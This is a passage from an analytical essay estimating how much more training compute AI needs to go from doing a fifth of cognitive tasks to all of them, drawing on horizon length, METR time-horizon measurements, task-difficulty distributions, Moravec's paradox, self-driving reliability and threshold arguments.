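log₁₀(horizon length at the endpoint ÷ horizon length at the startpoint)

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts with an extreme case, in which AI can learn a fifth of tasks with a horizon of one second but needs a horizon of one year to learn all of them. Those horizons differ by a factor of about 30 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that the startpoint would need more than a second and the endpoint less than a year. From 10 seconds to one month is a factor of about 260,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude, which Davidson reports as "more than 5". The gap would be wider if the harder tasks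 also needed a bigger model.

Davidson gave this argument a weight of only 2 out of 5. He thought it was debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept, and he didn't know whether AI at the startpoint and AI at the endpoint would be trained with very different horizons. He would give the argument more weight if the endpoint turned out to need an enormous amount of compute, because long horizons would then be a likely reason, and AI trained on short horizons could still do plenty of valuable work.

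The argument is also ambiguous, because the horizon length of a task can be much shorter than the task. Suppose a programmer spends a month building a payment system and runs tests every few minutes. If those tests are a good guide to whether the whole system will work, the task has a short horizon, because a model can learn from them without waiting for the end of the month. Choosing which system to build is also a long task, but it has a long horizon, since nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

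### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson also compared two AI systems of similar size. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, has 139 million parameters. GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, has 117 million. But AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 1e19, a difference of 4.3 orders of magnitude. Under the squared scaling rule, the difference in size would account for only a factor of 1.4.

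Horizon length is part of the explanation, because AlphaStar learned largely through reinforcement learning and a StarCraft game goes on for many minutes before anyone wins. Davidson also points to AlphaStar's league training, in which many versions of the program played one another, and to its training data, which were noisier than text. He suspects that reinforcement learning generally takes several orders of magnitude more compute than language modelling at the same model size, but he didn't check this against other systems.

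Comparing models of the same size is odd, though, because AlphaStar could beat nearly every human player while GPT-1 couldn't do any job. The gap is about the compute it takes to perform tasks, and by that measure writing seems to need more than StarCraft, since training GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as training AlphaStar. So the comparison is good evidence that reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute to train a small model, but much weaker evidence that some paid tasks need 4 orders of magnitude more compute than others.

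If there is such a penalty, it could add to the differences between benchmarks. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* imagines that the training compute needed for reinforcement learning tasks varies by more than 4 orders of magnitude, as it seems to for language tasks, and that reinforcement learning also adds a further 4 or more. The hardest reinforcement learning task would then need over 8 orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest language task. This matters only if people are paid to do all of those tasks.

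It also requires a single task to be hard in both ways. Suppose legal advice needs a large model but can be learned from text, while tidying a kitchen needs reinforcement learning but only a small model. Each might take 4 orders of magnitude more compute than bookkeeping, and the gap would still be 4 orders of magnitude. Adding AlphaStar's 4 orders of magnitude to the 5 from horizon length would also count some of the same compute twice, because a long horizon is one reason AlphaStar needed so much compute.

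### How long a task AI can now finish

AI developers have since tested the argument fairly well. They train models mostly on text, with feedback on every word, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. If AI had to train on month-long tasks to do month-long work, models trained this way should have been able to do only short tasks.

METR's time horizon is the best available measure of whether they did. It describes what a model can do, unlike horizon length, which is about how a model learns. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to how each model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 percent. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

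GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-3's was about 9 seconds and GPT-4's was between 5 and 6 minutes. By the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about 5 hours. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 20 percent chance that it would pass about 40 hours. In March, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

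In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Those tasks are about 16,000 times as long as the ones GPT-3 could finish.

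Time horizons have also been doubling faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of 7 months since 2019, possibly falling to 4 months in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt puts it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal reports the latest figure, 3.6 months. A tenfold increase requires 3.3 doublings, which take almost two years at the 7-month pace and one year at the latest pace.

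### Converting task length into compute

The table gives rough estimates of how much effective compute each tenfold increase in task length has taken in three periods, all at a 50 percent success rate.

| Period | Increase in task length | Increase in effective compute (orders of magnitude) | Orders of magnitude per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 2.8–3.8 | 1.8–2.4 |
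| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25 times | 2.9–4.7 | 2.1–3.4 |
| GPT-5 to November 2026 | 18 times | 2.2–3.4 | 1.7–2.7 |

The compute figure in the top row is the earlier estimate for that generation. Developers haven't published enough about newer models to repeat that calculation, so the other rows use Ho and colleagues' capability scale and the rate at which Meta's LLaMA models rose on it with more compute. The GPT-4 to GPT-5 row is based on the assumption that models improved at the average pace, 0.55 units a year, for 29 months. The bottom row is based on the 24-point gap on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out 15 months later, and on the assumption that time horizons doubled every 3.6 months in between.

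A reasonable central estimate is 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute for each tenfold increase in task length. But effective compute in the two lower rows is inferred from performance, so those rows show how much a LLaMA model would have to grow to improve as much. Physical compute has risen far less. From GPT-3 to GPT-5, task length grew about 900-fold and physical training compute probably less than 1,900-fold, so each tenfold increase in length took at most about 1.1 orders of magnitude of physical compute.

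The rate may not be constant either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

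This affects the middle row of the table most, since about half of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was in the easy range. If that half took almost no compute, the other half took about 5 orders of magnitude of compute per tenfold increase. The newest models are well past the easy range, but the bottom row is still close to 2, possibly because developers have become better at training for exactly the kind of task METR uses. The estimates are also rough, so the difference may mean little.

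### The limits of the measurements

The figures for the longest tasks are the least reliable. For an earlier version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable on that set of tasks. The November update has longer tasks, but METR also had to estimate how long those would take people.

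METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally wouldn't change the conversion into compute. It would be a bigger problem if METR had timed more skilled people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

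Requiring a higher success rate makes the time horizon much shorter but has little effect on how fast it grows. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 percent success. It hasn't measured 99 percent, which many jobs require, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The choice of tasks is the most important limitation for estimating the gap. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. METR has found that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks also need little background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might take much less.

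Real work seems to be much harder for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal OpenAI and Google figures on AI's performance on real research tasks. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If each tenfold increase in task length takes 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, AI would need about 3 more orders of magnitude to do real tasks as long as the extrapolated ones. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, a tenfold increase in the length of real tasks takes more than 2 orders of magnitude.

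### What reinforcement learning on long tasks costs

A model trained by reinforcement learning on a long task has to produce the whole attempt, which may run to a million tokens, before it gets a grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, whereas learning to predict text gives the model feedback at every token. This is the modern form of the horizon length argument, and it is correct but incomplete.

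What it leaves open is how many attempts a model needs. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so an attempt of a million tokens costs

8 × 10¹¹ parameters and operations × 10⁶ tokens = 8e17 FLOP

A million attempts would cost 8e23 FLOP, which is about 4 percent of what GPT-4 took to train. But if the model needed one attempt for every token in GPT-3's training data, it would need 300 billion attempts. That would cost 2.4e29 FLOP, or more than 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. (These figures leave out the extra work of keeping track of a very long attempt, and chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it.)

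Bio Anchors described something like the compute-heavy version, in which long attempts supply most of the training data. In practice, a model can already program and read an error message when reinforcement learning begins. It still has to learn to use these skills over a long task, but this seems to take far fewer attempts than learning everything from scratch.

The results so far suggest that reinforcement learning brings steady gains but takes a lot of compute. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling it up a lot would bring 8-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

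Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for initial training. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute 100-fold only doubles the total, but the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers who started from a low base could therefore lengthen the tasks their AI can do with little extra compute for a while, and further gains of this kind will take more.

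Reinforcement learning is also much less effective when nobody can check the result quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest tests included some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has to take especially long, so task length can't be the only difficulty.

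### Whether long tasks multiply the compute

AI can now do week-long software tasks despite having trained on far fewer week-long examples than short ones. So the original argument was wrong that task length multiplies the compute needed for the whole of training. It may still be right about tasks with slow or unclear feedback, such as choosing a research direction or running a company, if skills learned elsewhere don't carry over to them.

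Each tenfold increase in task length has still taken 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is more than the 1 order of magnitude that horizon length alone would add. But that compute also made models better at almost everything else, so someone who estimates the gap from benchmarks and then adds 5 orders of magnitude for long tasks is probably counting much of the same improvement twice.

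Task length can still give a separate estimate of the gap, if we can specify how long a task AI must be able to do at the startpoint and at the endpoint. Davidson's 10 seconds is too short for the startpoint, since GPT-3 could do tasks of about that length but was far from able to do a fifth of paid work. If the startpoint requires day-long tasks and the endpoint year-long ones, task length grows about 250-fold and the gap is 4.8 orders of magnitude. If the startpoint requires week-long tasks instead, the gap is 3.4 orders of magnitude.

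However, a year may be too long for the endpoint. Davidson's tasks are the smallest pieces that work can be divided into, and most year-long projects consist of many shorter tasks. METR likewise doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If the longest indivisible tasks take only a month, going from week-long tasks to month-long ones would take 1.3 orders of magnitude more training compute.

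## Whether a few very hard tasks widen the gap

The gap ends at AI that can perform every cognitive task, so a few tasks that need far more training compute than the rest could account for most of it, even if hardly anyone does them for a living.

### How much depends on the word "all"

Imagine lining up all cognitive work from the lowest training requirement to the highest, with each task taking up as much of the line as people earned from it. Suppose the requirements, in orders of magnitude, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve that describes adult height) with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of work then lies within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the middle. The 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so

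distance from 20 percent = 1.5 × (z + 0.84)

where z is how many standard deviations above the mean the higher percentile lies. The last column of the table assumes that people earn about $50 trillion a year in total.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | z | Distance from 20 percent (orders of magnitude) | Yearly pay for the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.84 | 2.5 | $10 trillion |
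| 95 percent | 1.64 | 3.7 | $2.5 trillion |
| 99 percent | 2.33 | 4.8 | $500 billion |
| 99.9 percent | 3.09 | 5.9 | $50 billion |
| 100 percent | none | no finite value | nothing |

Two forecasters could agree about how hard every task is and still put the gap at 3.7 and 5.9 orders of magnitude, because one measures it up to 95 percent of tasks and the other up to 99.9 percent. At Davidson's average growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that is a difference of more than four years. Davidson's central estimate of 4 orders of magnitude would take AI to about 97 percent on this curve. His endpoint is "about" 100 percent, so it is unclear whether 97 percent is close enough.

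The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the spread. With a standard deviation of 1, the distances from 20 percent of tasks to 95 and 99.9 percent are 2.5 and 3.9, and with 2 they are 5.0 and 7.9.

A bell curve has no upper limit, but an economy has a finite number of tasks, so one of them must be the hardest. How hard it is depends on how finely the work is divided. If work consisted of 1,000 equal tasks drawn at random from this curve, the hardest would on average be about 6.1 orders of magnitude above the 20th percentile, and with a million tasks it would be about 8.6. The size of the gap also depends on where it starts. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* describes it as the distance from the easiest economically useful task to the hardest. On this curve, even the distance from the 0.1th percentile to the 99.9th is 9.3 orders of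 magnitude.

### Whether the hard tasks ever run out

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how different distributions of task complexity would affect automation and wages. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every task people can. They order tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the compute a machine needs to do the task. In their model, the level of complexity that machines can handle rises exponentially over time, and they can automate every task below that level.

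In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit. Each tenfold rise in the task complexity that machines can handle removes the same fraction of the tasks still left to people, so some always remain. People start with 39 percent of tasks, and their share shrinks by 1 percent of itself each year. At that rate, it takes about 370 years to fall to 1 percent of all tasks and another 230 years to fall to 0.1 percent.

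In two other scenarios complexity has a maximum, and automation finishes after 20 years in one and 5 in the other. The shape of the distribution is more informative than these dates, which are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Both scenarios spread tasks evenly across orders of magnitude up to the maximum, so the last 1 percent of tasks spans no more orders of magnitude than any other 1 percent. If training requirements looked like this and the gap were 4 orders of magnitude, stopping at 99 percent of tasks would reduce it only to 3.95. Requiring all tasks instead of 99 percent therefore widens the gap much more if the hard tasks thin out gradually than if they stop abruptly.

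A fourth scenario combines the two shapes. AI takes over a large share of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to rise around year 9, once the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

Korinek and Suh think there could be a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. That's a good reason to expect a limit on the compute needed to run AI on a task, but the gap is in training compute. Current methods might need an enormous training run to learn something a brain does in a second. Still, people learn all of these jobs within a lifetime, so it's hard to believe that any of them requires infinite training under every possible method.

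Some jobs could also stay out of AI's reach because society may decide to reserve them for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. A legal ban wouldn't widen the gap, because the gap depends on what AI could do. But if customers are paying for a human being, no amount of compute would let AI profitably replace that person, so any usable definition of "all tasks" has to exclude such work.

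Korinek and Suh also define tasks much more narrowly than job catalogues do. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and noticing when students look confused. They argue that new jobs only recombine such tasks. If so, new jobs needn't introduce harder tasks, but a single hard task can be part of many jobs. If one such task took 2 percent of everyone's working day, AI that could do everything else would perform 98 percent of tasks, measured by working time, but couldn't do any job completely.

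### How long it would take to cross a very wide gap

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year or more. One objection is that automation will take too long. They explain that this would require task difficulty to have a wide or fat-tailed distribution (one with more extreme values than a bell curve), so that AI could take over some tasks early but would need many orders of magnitude more compute or data for others.

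The widest plausible gap they had seen in investigations of this kind was about 10 orders of magnitude. They thought AI would cross even that fairly quickly, and that 30 to 40 years was about the slowest the transition could be. This is already cautious, because it implies growth of only 0.25 to 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. At Davidson's 0.5, crossing 10 would take 20 years. (Their gap starts when AI first has a noticeable effect on the whole economy, which may be well before it can do 20 percent of tasks, so their 10 isn't directly comparable with the top of Davidson's range.)

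They also argue that the last tasks will be worth the most, because tasks depend on one another. A factory with unlimited designers still stops if nobody can repair the machines. In their simple model, unlimited machine labour can raise output 100-fold if it covers 90 percent of tasks, and 10,000-fold if it covers 99 percent. Both figures assume that tasks depend on one another about as strongly as capital and labour do in economists' higher estimates.

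The last 1 percent of tasks, measured by 2020 pay, would be an enormous bottleneck by the time AI could do everything else. That makes it harder to justify leaving them out of "all". It also gives developers a huge incentive to spend money on automating them, which would shorten the time needed to close the gap without reducing the compute required. But spending more on compute helps only if a lack of compute is what keeps AI from doing these tasks.

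### Moravec's paradox

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that general-purpose robotics may be in the tail of very hard tasks. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI that does formal reasoning is easier to build than AI that sees and moves as well as a person. Davidson counts the brain's control of movement but not the movement itself, so the gap would widen if AI couldn't guide a robot hand to turn a valve, but not if the hand were just too weak to turn it.

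*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops Moravec's evolutionary explanation, that natural selection has had far longer to improve sight and movement than abstract reasoning. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's connections, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and how it learns. Erdil estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP by age 30. Leading AI systems already used more compute than that and much more data, so where people still did better, the brain probably had better algorithms.

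An example with invented numbers shows how this could widen the gap. Suppose a brain needs 1e23 FLOP to learn to write reports and the same amount to learn to repair cars. If AI's methods are 100 times less efficient than the brain's at learning to write reports and a million times less efficient at learning to repair cars, AI needs 1e25 FLOP of training for reports and 1e29 FLOP for repairs, a difference of 4 orders of magnitude.

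Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering, the abstract parts of research, digital art and much of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. His rough guide is that AI will automate a skill sooner if the best people far surpass the typical person after equal training. The best mathematicians are many times as productive as typical ones, but people differ much less in muscle control, which suggests that evolution has already optimised it heavily. AI has indeed begun automating software early, and now finishes week-long programming tasks. However, programming also has abundant data and automatic tests, so its early automation is only weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation. The last tasks to be automated may not all be manual, since an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil extends Moravec's paradox to agency and common sense, which most office jobs require.

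The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), mainly because nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, and the reverse, such as searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Leaving those out is bound to make difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look like opposites. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that the two are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

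This is a good reason not to rely on the paradox to predict which tasks AI will master next. But the gap depends on how widely training requirements vary, and they could vary by 8 orders of magnitude even if they were unrelated to what people find hard. Tasks that are hard for everyone also matter less than they seem to. No one can reliably predict share prices, for example, so AI would only have to do as well as the people now paid to try.

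Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when AI got much better at recognising objects. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, but researchers hadn't yet applied them on graphics chips, which supplied the necessary computing power. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough. This seems right, but it doesn't show that vision was easy. Vision may have had a high compute requirement that researchers finally met. Before researchers meet such a requirement, it's hard to tell whether a task needs 2 more orders of magnitude of compute or 10.

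Economic models can make the hardest tasks look very slow to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. If the physical work needs infinite compute, people keep it forever. These numbers are illustrative and concern running AI, not training it. The delay is long largely because compute is assumed to grow only 22 percent a year, or 0.09 orders of magnitude. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the 10-million-fold increase would take 14 years instead of 80. Bara's figure for physical work is equivalent to about 3e17 FLOP per second for each worker, roughly 30 times the top of Erdil's range for an entire brain.

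### Scarce data and unwritten knowledge

AI partly makes up for its less efficient learning with more data, so tasks with little data may be especially hard. Erdil compares the brain to a model with 100 trillion parameters. Chinchilla had 20 tokens of training text per parameter. In the same proportion, a model as large as the brain would need 2 quadrillion tokens, and training it would take

6 × 10¹⁴ parameters × 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens = 1.2e30 FLOP

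This is 5 to 7 orders of magnitude more than Erdil's estimate for a brain's first 30 years. The calculation extrapolates the Chinchilla result far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, but it shows how much data current methods might need to compensate.

For some jobs, that much data doesn't exist. Erdil expects shortages to be particularly severe in senior management, although developers can pay people to produce examples or generate them artificially. Feedback can be scarce too. Narayanan's example is law, where nobody can quickly and accurately judge millions of arguments. (He also suggests that existing medical knowledge will limit medical AI. That limit applies to doctors as well, so it needn't stop AI from matching them.)

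Davidson notes that his framework leaves out data, and suggests that a fuller version might measure a combined gap in compute and data. Compute was already doubling every one to three years but the supply of good data wasn't, so a data gap could take longer to cross than a compute gap. The data gap could also close suddenly if someone found a cheap way to collect the missing examples.

AI can learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't fully explain, is a less basic barrier than it once seemed. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on programmers' ability to plan explicitly for every contingency, but later methods overturned this prediction, as Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out. Know-how that no one has recorded, such as how a mechanic feels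 that a bolt is about to strip, remains difficult. Such a task might require a huge amount of training today but a modest amount after a company has put sensors on a few thousand wrenches.

### Driverless cars and successive nines

Driving requires perception, quick control and good judgement in rare situations, and mistakes can kill people. Impressive demonstrations of self-driving go back decades. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, remembers a ride in a Waymo car around 2014 as perfect (interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025).

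One perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable, because a car that fails on 1 mile in 100 still has an 82 percent chance of completing 20 miles without a failure. By Patel's figure, a person makes a driving mistake about once every 400,000 miles, so that car would fail about 4,000 times as often.

Karpathy calls the rest of the work a "march of nines". The first nine is working 90 percent of the time, the second is 99 percent and the third is 99.9 percent, and he thinks each takes the same amount of work. Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Near the top of the S-curve for benchmark scores, each tenfold cut in errors also takes a fixed number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, about 2.3 divided by the curve's slope.

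A car that fails on 1 mile in 10 would have to fail 40,000 times less often to match Patel's figure for people, a gain of about 4.6 nines of reliability. That would take about 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute if the slope is 2, and nearly 11 if it is 1. The need for reliability alone could therefore make a task one of the last that AI can do, even if AI learned the basic skill early.

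These numbers are very uncertain because they come from slopes typical of benchmarks, and nobody knows whether the curve keeps the same shape down to a failure rate of one in 400,000. Karpathy was also describing engineering work, which can reduce errors through better sensors as well as more training. Patel adds that a car has to react immediately, which limits the size of the model it can use. Much office work doesn't have that constraint.

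Driverless cars were in use by the October 2025 interview, but Karpathy still considered the job far from finished. He said that deployments were small and uneconomic, and that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers might expect, though he stressed that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. Three months later, Narayanan wrote that driverless cars and trucks were already on the road and that the cars were much safer than human drivers. Both could be right, because a car can be very safe on the routes its operator has chosen and still need help elsewhere.

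Remote staff also make it harder to say how much of driving AI can do. If one person could look after 20 cars, AI would be doing about 95 percent of the work 20 drivers used to do. The remaining 5 percent would be the strange situations the cars couldn't handle. In the bell-curve example, going from 95 to 99.9 percent takes another 2.2 orders of magnitude of training compute.

Narayanan instead takes the history of self-driving cars as evidence that even successful inventions take a long time to spread. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he thinks there was little reason to doubt that the technology would eventually work. Any delay that came from regulation or from building up fleets of cars doesn't count towards the gap, but the time spent adding Karpathy's nines of reliability does, because a car that makes too many mistakes can't yet do the job.

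Karpathy thinks production software needs this much reliability too, since one error can expose the personal records of millions of people. Patel notes that AI writing code around the clock would get through the equivalent of a driver's seven years between mistakes much sooner than a person would. But a bad first draft of a report does little harm, and someone will usually correct it. In many jobs, the people AI would replace make mistakes every day.

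Patel also questioned whether automating other jobs would follow the same course as driverless cars. Car developers spent years on basic perception and common sense, which newer models can bring to many jobs at once. Adapting such a model to a new job might be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that newer models are more general, but said they still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers need to fill. If Patel is right, developers will need to do much of the work for the hardest tasks only once, rather than separately for each task.

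## Why many tasks might become automatable at once

Many tasks require the same abilities, though most of the estimates so far treat each task as having its own training requirement. A lawyer, an accountant and a manager all have to remember what happened last month, so AI that gains this ability may go from failing at all three jobs to succeeding at them. Employers may also get little use out of AI until it can do nearly all of a job. Either effect could make the gap in training compute narrower than the differences between benchmarks suggest.

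### A threshold of generality

Suppose a job needs four abilities: writing clearly, keeping to a long plan, noticing one's own errors and learning on the job. AI manages each of the first three 95 percent of the time but the last only 10 percent of the time. If the job requires all four, AI succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Raising the last ability to 95 percent raises the success rate to 81 percent, and AI also improves sharply at every other job that was held back by the same ability.

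Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that something like this is likely in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small, smooth change in the ingredients of a process can greatly change the result.
2. This happened at least once with intelligence. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, but only humans got to the moon.
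3. AI may lack an ingredient that never held humans back, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.
4. Supplying that ingredient could therefore make AI much more capable at a stroke.

The first premise is clearly true of some things, such as the nuclear chain reaction that Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example. If each neutron leads to 0.99 more on average, a single neutron produces a chain of about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. At 1.01, the number of neutrons per generation grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 generations. The second premise repeats the chimpanzee comparison, and accumulated culture may explain much of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that language and science needn't be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

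The third premise is a guess about what is missing, and they say that nobody knows how far away any threshold is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, which would take about 1 order of magnitude more training compute under the squared scaling rule. But by their figures, GPT models grew about a thousandfold in four years (the figure for GPT-4 is unofficial). That is more than six triplings, and none of them made AI able to do most jobs.

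The other possibility they mention is that AI needs a new architecture and a decade of research. AI might then improve very suddenly once someone had the right idea, but this wouldn't make the gap narrow. Davidson defines the gap using 2020 methods, so it would include all the extra compute those methods would need to make up for the missing idea. That could be an enormous amount, or no amount might be enough.

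In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a response to a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, Soares gives a more general reason to expect jumps. He thinks that what a mind can achieve probably doesn't rise smoothly with the depth and quality of its thinking. For example, someone who gets 90 percent of the way through designing a tiny machine doesn't have a machine that does 90 percent of the work. He also expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time.

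Carlsmith was unconvinced by the machine example. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. Word processors also improved from version to version. He found the example of the six-year-olds more persuasive, and thought it plausible that a model with 1e16 parameters would think much better than one with 1e15. That is a tenfold difference in size, so under the squared rule even this jump would take 2 orders of magnitude more compute.

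### What happens before the threshold

Even if most tasks become possible together, the gap can still be wide. In the earlier imaginary economy of five equal tasks, bookkeeping needs 1e27 FLOP and running a company needs 1e34. Suppose translation, programming and legal advice need the same ability to learn on the job as running a company does, so AI can't do any of the four until 1e34. Four-fifths of the economy then becomes automatable at once, but the gap is still 7 orders of magnitude because AI could already do bookkeeping at 1e27. The gap disappears only if bookkeeping also needs the ability to learn on the job.

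Davidson makes a similar point in a 2023 forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, using a graph adapted from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. In the graph, most tasks lie in a large hump, with a tail of easier ones before it. AI can do some tasks in the tail despite being much less capable than people overall, because it has read so much, works fast and never gets bored. If those strengths let it do a fifth of all tasks before it reaches the hump, or if the hump is wide, AI that can do them all will be much harder to build than AI that can do a fifth.

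Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Tractors and threshing machines were nowhere near able to do the rest. AI might likewise do a fifth of the tasks of 2020 by simple methods that don't lead to the other four-fifths. This is easy to overlook in arguments about thresholds, which mostly concern the hardest tasks rather than the easiest fifth.

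### Many uneven systems

The researcher Eric Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, none of which needs to be as general as a person. Davidson's framework fits this picture best, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*, because it asks only whether AI systems can do all the tasks between them. If developers build each service separately, there is no reason for the services to arrive together. (Davidson does expect a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything to follow very soon after the collection is complete.)

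Quantity can also make up for quality. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the compute that trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens could generate about 4.2 trillion. A person producing 10,000 tokens a day would need over a million years to match that. When work is easy to divide up or answers are easy to check, many mediocre attempts may be as good as one expert's, and AI becomes useful long before it thinks as well as a person. This makes the startpoint earlier and the gap wider. However, some work can't be divided up this way, as in Soares's example of the six-year-olds.

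The models of 2026 are uneven. They can finish week-long programming tasks but trail most groups of people on abstract puzzles. This is consistent with abilities being separate, but also with the threshold argument, because a system that lacks one important ability will look uneven until it gains that ability.

Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities behind many test scores, might seem able to settle whether many tasks will become automatable at once. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists attribute partly to general intelligence. Similarly, Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives each AI model a single level of ability, while the four-axis version of the index gives each model four.

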